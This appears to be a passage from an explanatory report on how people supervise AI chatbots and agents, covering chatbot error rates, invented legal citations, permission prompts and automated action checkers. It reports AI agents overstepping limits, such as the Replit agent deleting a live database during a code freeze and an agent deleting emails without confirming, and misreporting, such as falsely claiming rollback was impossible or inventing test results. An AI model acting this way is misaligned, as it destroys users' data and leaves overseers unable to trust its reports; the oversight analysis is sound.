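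The notice would not have closed that gap, because some users left out important details, as in the 2018 study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and some did not adopt the chatbot's correct suggestion. Newer models may do better at asking for missing details. But a company that tests its chatbot without users, on complete questions, will overestimate how well it works for customers.

### Links that few people follow

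Links to sources should make an answer quicker to check because the user does not have to search, but they help only if the linked page supports the answer. In the EBU and BBC study, journalists at 22 broadcasters found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses, including claims that the cited page did not contain and links to pages that did not exist. The figure was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the links "ceremonial citations" because they made an answer look well researched without supporting it. A user who sees links but opens none may trust the answer more than if it had no links.

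Most users probably open few of the links that chatbots provide. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports a lower figure from a Reuters Institute survey, in which 4% of people said they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom may rarely use a chatbot, so it understates how often chatbot users click.

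A user who distrusts a chatbot's correct answer and turns to a search engine instead could end up worse informed. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

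### How often the answers are wrong

Recent tests found very different error rates, even for similar questions. The voting figures below come from a study for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, as reported by NPR. The figure from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, comes from Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, published just before the election.

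| Tester and date | Questions | Chatbots or models | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | News | 4 | 45% had a significant issue of some kind |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | News | 4 | 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | How to vote | 7 | 13.9% were wrong or outdated |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | All election questions | 7 | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
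| Forum AI, autumn 2026 | Elections | 8 | Almost 40% had a factual error |

People often misread the 45%, the best-known of these figures. The EBU encouraged this with the title of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Many of the answers in the 45% had poor sourcing or too little context, and less than half of the 45% had serious factual problems. The testers used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, even though the earlier test had used paid versions of some of the products. But the EBU was still citing the 45% in July 2026, in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks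 that protect public service media* (2026).

The gap between 5.1% and almost 40% is too large to come from the choice of chatbots alone. The two groups asked different questions and must have counted errors differently. Forum AI also used its own AI model to grade the answers in an earlier round, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers in that round were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, users who take polish as a sign of accuracy will be misled, but graders other than the company's own software need to confirm the finding.

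Of the answers about voting, 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step, which is probably the most useful figure for a voter. Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The standard notice does not indicate which product users should check most.

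Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some of its safeguards may have been off because the researchers ran part of the test through its programming interface. The researchers said they had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found similar results. Neither side appears to have published that comparison. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers and was still testing them. Google said it had strict protections on election topics, after Forum AI found that Gemini had given Pennsylvania voters a mail-in ballot request deadline that was a week too late.

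### Lawyers who filed invented cases

*Mata v. Avianca* showed in 2023 that even lawyers can fail to supervise a chatbot. They should be among the best at it, since they have the training and databases to check its answers and can lose their reputations if they do not. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited several court decisions that it had invented. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after reading it only for style.

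According to the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Avianca's lawyers then wrote that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked up one of them, *Varghese*, without finding it, but supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Looking up the case was the right check and gave the correct result, but he trusted the chatbot more than the search.

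When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt began with a claim over one man's death, then switched to another man who had missed a flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A careful reader could have spotted that fake without searching a legal database, but current models would probably write a more convincing one.

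Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also found that both men had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had confessed early.

In some later cases, lawyers delegated the checking to AI as well. A law clerk in Louisiana caught invented quotations in a lawyer's draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotations false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. A lawyer in New York had AI review a brief three times but did not check the citations himself,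 and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that after he repeated the offense despite warnings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. The client had been in no position to catch the error. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

A second chatbot can find some mistakes, but it may also accept a false citation because it looks right. Looking the case up in a database is a better test because the result does not depend on how convincing the citation looks. Citations from specialized legal tools need the same check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from such tools.

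### Is the number of invented citations falling?

The usual source for the number of such cases is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

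The quarterly figures for 2026 have nevertheless fallen, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes this mostly to better AI models and tools. In April he still thought the rate was rising, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

Some of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding cases. The Straits Times put the total at 1,600 in June, so Charlotin has added 734 since then, but only 493 of the cases date from July or later. Some of the other 241 were decided in June, and the rest must be older cases that he found late. The third-quarter figure will probably grow in the same way, which could erase the drop of 59 from the second quarter. The fourth-quarter figure looks low enough to suggest a real decline, but it is also the least complete.

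The database cannot show how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and filings in which AI made no mistakes. Also, only 18 of the 50 most recent cases it listed in early May 2026 involved lawyers, while 28 involved people representing themselves. These people have the same duty to the court as lawyers but less access to legal databases and less knowledge of what a real citation looks like. Judges in those 50 cases often gave them only a warning.

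Penalties for lawyers have been rising. KIOS reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. Some courts also require lawyers to label AI-generated work so that others know which filings to check. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, expects such labels to become useless once AI is part of all the software lawyers use. He is probably right, because a label on every brief would be as uninformative as the notice under every chatbot answer.

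### A customer who did not have to check

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot's answers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

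The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. It also argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected both arguments. He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

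This seems right, because the link would have helped Moffatt only if he had known which page to believe. Air Canada wrote the policy and ran the chatbot, so it could have checked one against the other once for all its customers, which would be less wasteful than making each customer do it.

In both rulings, the party that passed on a chatbot's text was held responsible for it. Schwartz and LoDuca gave the text to a court as their own work, and Air Canada gave its chatbot's text to a customer as its own information. Neither case decided what the maker of a general chatbot owes a user who relies on a wrong answer about voting or medicine, since OpenAI was not a party to *Mata* and Air Canada was describing its own fares.

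*Moffatt* is also a limited precedent because it is a small-claims decision and the airline presented little evidence. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the error may not have come from a language model. The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could make mistakes. A company could add such a notice and argue that customers were no longer entitled to rely on the chatbot's answers, but it would then have to explain why it offered those answers.

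### Claims that a notice cannot repair

A notice also does little good if the company's advertising tells people they don't need to check. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought such a case against DoNotPay, which sold an online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had employed no lawyers to assess the chatbot's legal work.

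DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It may no longer claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

The company's customers could not easily supervise the product, because people who buy a cheap substitute for a lawyer usually cannot judge legal work. The order requires the company to do the testing before the purchase, which is more realistic than expecting each customer to review a contract or a demand letter. But it does not require the documents to be correct, and a company that avoids comparing its chatbot with a professional can still sell it with a disclaimer in small print.

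## AI agents that ask permission before they act

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent's error may cause damage before the user sees anything to check. Makers therefore have their agents stop and ask permission at certain points. The prompt gives users time to think, but most seem to use very little of it.

### How Operator divided the work

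OpenAI released Operator, one of its first agents, to Pro subscribers in the United States in January 2025. Operator used screenshots to interpret web pages in its own browser, then clicked and typed to do tasks such as ordering groceries.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator was meant to ask the user for approval before any significant step, such as submitting an order or sending an email. When a site required a password or payment details, Operator handed the browser to the user and took no screenshots while they typed. The user had to watch it work on email and financial sites. Operator declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions.

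OpenAI enforced supervision of Operator with a "watch mode" that paused it when the user became inactive or left the page. This checked that the user was present, much as a torque sensor checks for a hand on the steering wheel, but the user could keep the page open without reading it. OpenAI could enforce its rule more strictly than a carmaker can, because a browser can stop at any moment without endangering anyone.

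OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, before the company added these safeguards, the model made 13 errors in a test of 100 everyday tasks. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five were more serious: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. The two figures are close, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users always notice the mistake when Operator asks. If they do, 5 serious errors per 100 tasks would fall to 0.4. If they notice only half of the mistakes when asked, 2.7 would remain.

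Some of these errors would be easy to miss. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator says it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them. The user sees the label's name but has to remember whether it contains any emails she wants to keep.

### What current agents ask for

In July 2025, OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said the agent would request permission "before taking actions of consequence". The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents at MIT, notes that the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue without a reply. Continuing is reasonable when the agent is choosing between two search results, but it is a poor substitute for getting approval when the choice matters. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, warned that the safeguards did not remove every risk and that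 users should keep monitoring the agent.

ChatGPT Work replaced ChatGPT agent on July 9, 2026, according to Spur, a company that sells customer-messaging software. Google had launched a competitor, auto browse for Chrome, on January 28 (Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026)). Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how the company divides the work.

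| Agent | What the user does herself | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | Enters passwords and payment details | Orders, emails and other significant steps |
| ChatGPT Work | Signs in to websites | Bookings and payments |
| Gemini in Chrome | Finalizes payments, accepts terms of service, creates accounts | Messages, web forms, calendar events, changes to her data, visits to sensitive health or financial sites |
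| Claude apps in auto mode | Nothing by default | Some actions that an automated check has blocked |

Having the user complete a payment herself is a stronger safeguard than a permission prompt, because it takes her to the checkout page, where she can see the price and quantity. Google says only that Gemini "may" hand over such steps, and it lists buying something without permission among the possible errors.

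Gemini Spark, another Google agent, asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing. The user approves the task before anyone knows what steps it will take, so this confirmation can't catch an error that arises halfway through.

Anthropic has moved away from having its AI agents ask users for permission. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions, allowing the safe ones and blocking the risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would work this way by default. Its main reason was evidence that users were not reading the permission prompts.

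### What developers do with the prompts

Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so these figures don't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do push back when they have something substantial to read, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

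A better test is to slip in a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

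The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of a long session. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

Experienced users also choose to see fewer permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

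Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that some users may have changed the default settings to suit themselves (The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study). Both explanations are plausible, but interrupting is a weaker safeguard than approving when an action is irreversible, because a user who sees the agent delete a folder can only stop it from deleting the next one.

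Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's test suggests they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
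| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Looks harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |

The last answer describes a sensible way to ration attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In the survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. An assistant that manages an inbox needs that access, so these users are very different from the customers that consumer agents are meant for.

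### What other people do with them

Consumer agents are easier to supervise than coding agents in one way, because most people can understand a request to send an email, whereas even a developer may struggle with a long command. But developers can usually restore old versions of their code, while nobody can reliably take back an email.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never"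 in advance for each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data).

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| An AI model, then the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

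People who saw every request approved two in five of those that went too far, even though there were only 18 prompts and they were written in plain language. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each prompt.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. In this group, 88% approved that call, which many travellers might welcome. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were away. It is harder to explain why 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, though no real file was at stake.

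Permission prompts also can't help when the agent doesn't recognize an action as significant. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. One agent agreed to share its user's data for personalized advertising without asking her first, because it treated this as a necessary part of subscribing to a content creator.

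Tang and colleagues then had people supervise an agent in a setup modelled on Operator's watch mode, where they could interrupt the agent and take over. The agent avoided more of the manipulation when supervised, but some manipulative designs still succeeded. Supervisors tended to focus too narrowly and found the job mentally demanding. People also fall for these designs out of habit when browsing alone, so a supervisor may share some of the agent's weaknesses.

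### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain English, and he described what happened in posts on X. Because he relied on the agent to write the code, he was somewhere between a developer and an ordinary consumer.

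Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent also had instructions in a project file to make no more changes without explicit permission. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and acted without permission after seeing what looked like an empty database. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model produces it after the event. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the project back to an earlier version, but he tried it and the rollback worked.

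Lemkin had given clear instructions, and reading prompts more closely would not have helped him, because the agent apparently ran the command without showing him one. The freeze was only a written instruction, which the agent could read and still not follow, and Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce it. He had already caught the agent inventing data, and afterwards he depended on its account of the damage, which was wrong on the point that mattered most to him.

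Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating the database an agent works on from the one an app's customers use. It also pointed users to its one-click restore and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable of these changes because it works even if the user isn't paying attention. A planning mode lets the software enforce a freeze that was previously only a request.

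By 2026, a similar failure had occurred in a personal inbox. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her real emails without asking and did not stop when she told it to.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have. In 56 of them, the model had not followed the user's instructions. Sometimes it ignored them. In other cases, the software had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the instructions from the text the model was working from.

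User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, and a user who approves the command also approves everything in the script.

The 80 reports don't show that permission prompts would have prevented the damage, since users might have approved the same actions one by one. Public reports also overrepresent dramatic failures, and nobody knows how many sessions went well, so the collection is more useful for studying how these failures happen than for estimating how often they do.

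It also shows that 40% of the cases with a known outcome caused some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. Most users known to have noticed the harm did so immediately, but they seldom learned of it from the agent. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

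A consumer who lets an agent work alone for an hour may have little to check except its final report. Google warns that Gemini in Chrome may confirm that a task is done when it isn't.

### Two hundred routine prompts and five that matter

An example shows why the number of prompts matters. Suppose an agent asks permission 205 times a day, 200 times for routine, harmless actions and five times for consequential ones, such as sending a message or spending money. Suppose also that 2% of the consequential requests are wrong. Over 200 working days, the user would get 41,000 requests and should refuse 20 of them, or one in 2,050.

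If she spent 30 seconds on each request, she would need an hour and 42 minutes a day. At three seconds each, she would need about ten minutes but would probably miss most of the errors. If she caught 14% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 17 of the 20 errors would get through.

Now assume that software hides the routine requests and recognizes 92% of the consequential ones, the same rate at which Operator asked for permission when it should have. She sees fewer than five requests a day, so spending 30 seconds on each takes a little over two minutes. In Yan's experiment, people blocked about 60% of overreaching actions when they decided on all 18 themselves. If she catches 60% of the wrong requests she sees, nine errors get through.

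Showing the user the smaller set of prompts works better than showing her everything, as long as she catches more than about 15% of the errors in the smaller set. The main danger is that some of the hidden requests may be harmful. At these catch rates, though, about 59 of the 40,000 routine requests would have to be harmful before hiding them did more damage than showing everything.

### Fewer prompts and plainer ones

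The 60% is the least certain number in this example, because people who see fewer prompts do not necessarily read them more carefully. In Yan's experiment, the people who set rules in advance got about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, perhaps because having written the rules made them feel protected. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

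That result should be treated with some caution because this group did not see the overreaching actions that its own "never" rules had blocked, and Yan recruited some of its members later than the other groups. Still, the design nominally gave people more control while protecting them less in practice.

Another remedy is to state what an action will do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name. The recipient is correct and the tool is permitted, but the file contains the full invoice data. The user cannot tell this from a prompt that shows only the next step.

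| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a plain statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

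Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues could not establish that the plain statement worked better than the full log, because a difference of that size could be due to chance. The plain statement did seem to save time, and few consumers would read a full log.

The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the ordinary one. At that pace, 205 requests a day would take almost two hours, so plain statements make sense only if the agent asks rarely. The volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Ordinary users would have much less reason to be suspicious. The statements also depend on software that can detect violations. The researchers' software detected 89.2% of them in a separate test, and a reassuring summary of a missed violation could do more harm than no summary.

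### Making actions reversible

If the user can undo an action, she can check the result instead of predicting it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent works with the changed files while the originals stay unchanged. The system also saves the state after each command, so the agent can go back if it detects a mistake. When the agent tries to read sensitive files, the system asks the user first, since she can't undo a password leak.

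The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often with the system as without it and needed less from the user.

The final review could cause fatigue too. A person who skims 200 prompts may also skim a list of 200 changed files. But she can check the list when she has time, and if the system keeps old versions after she accepts the changes, she can still undo a change she accepted by mistake.

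Consumer AI agents could choose actions that are easy to undo. An email agent could save drafts instead of sending them and move messages to the trash instead of deleting them. A shopping agent could prefer refundable bookings. Users have limited attention for permission prompts, which are best used for payments and public posts because these are harder to reverse.

### Letting another model do the checking

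The automated check in Claude Code has the best measured results of any remedy. It blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had reviewed, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. Human and automated review together would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the automated check alone.

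The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
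| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the product much less annoying but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorize every kind of deletion. These figures date from March 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

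Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the company looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

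An automated check is less useful if it refers doubtful actions back to the user. The model in Yan's experiment correctly flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instead tells the agent to find a safer way, although it may ask the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then something has probably gone wrong, and the user may have stopped following the work.

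*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that makers of agent products generally leave oversight to users, give them little help with it, and encourage a way of working that erodes the skills that oversight requires. The paper recommends that agents pause at well-chosen points and help the user catch up on what has happened. For most consumers, losing track of events is probably a bigger problem than losing skills, since a person who hasn't read her inbox for a month can't easily judge whether a reply is right.

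The case for automated review in consumer products is still mostly inferred from its use in programming. Anthropic says its published data are specific to Claude Code, though it used what it learned there to strengthen auto mode in its other products. An expert can often recognize a harmful command in code by looking at it, but judging whether an email reveals too much to a relative requires facts about the family that the checking model may not have.
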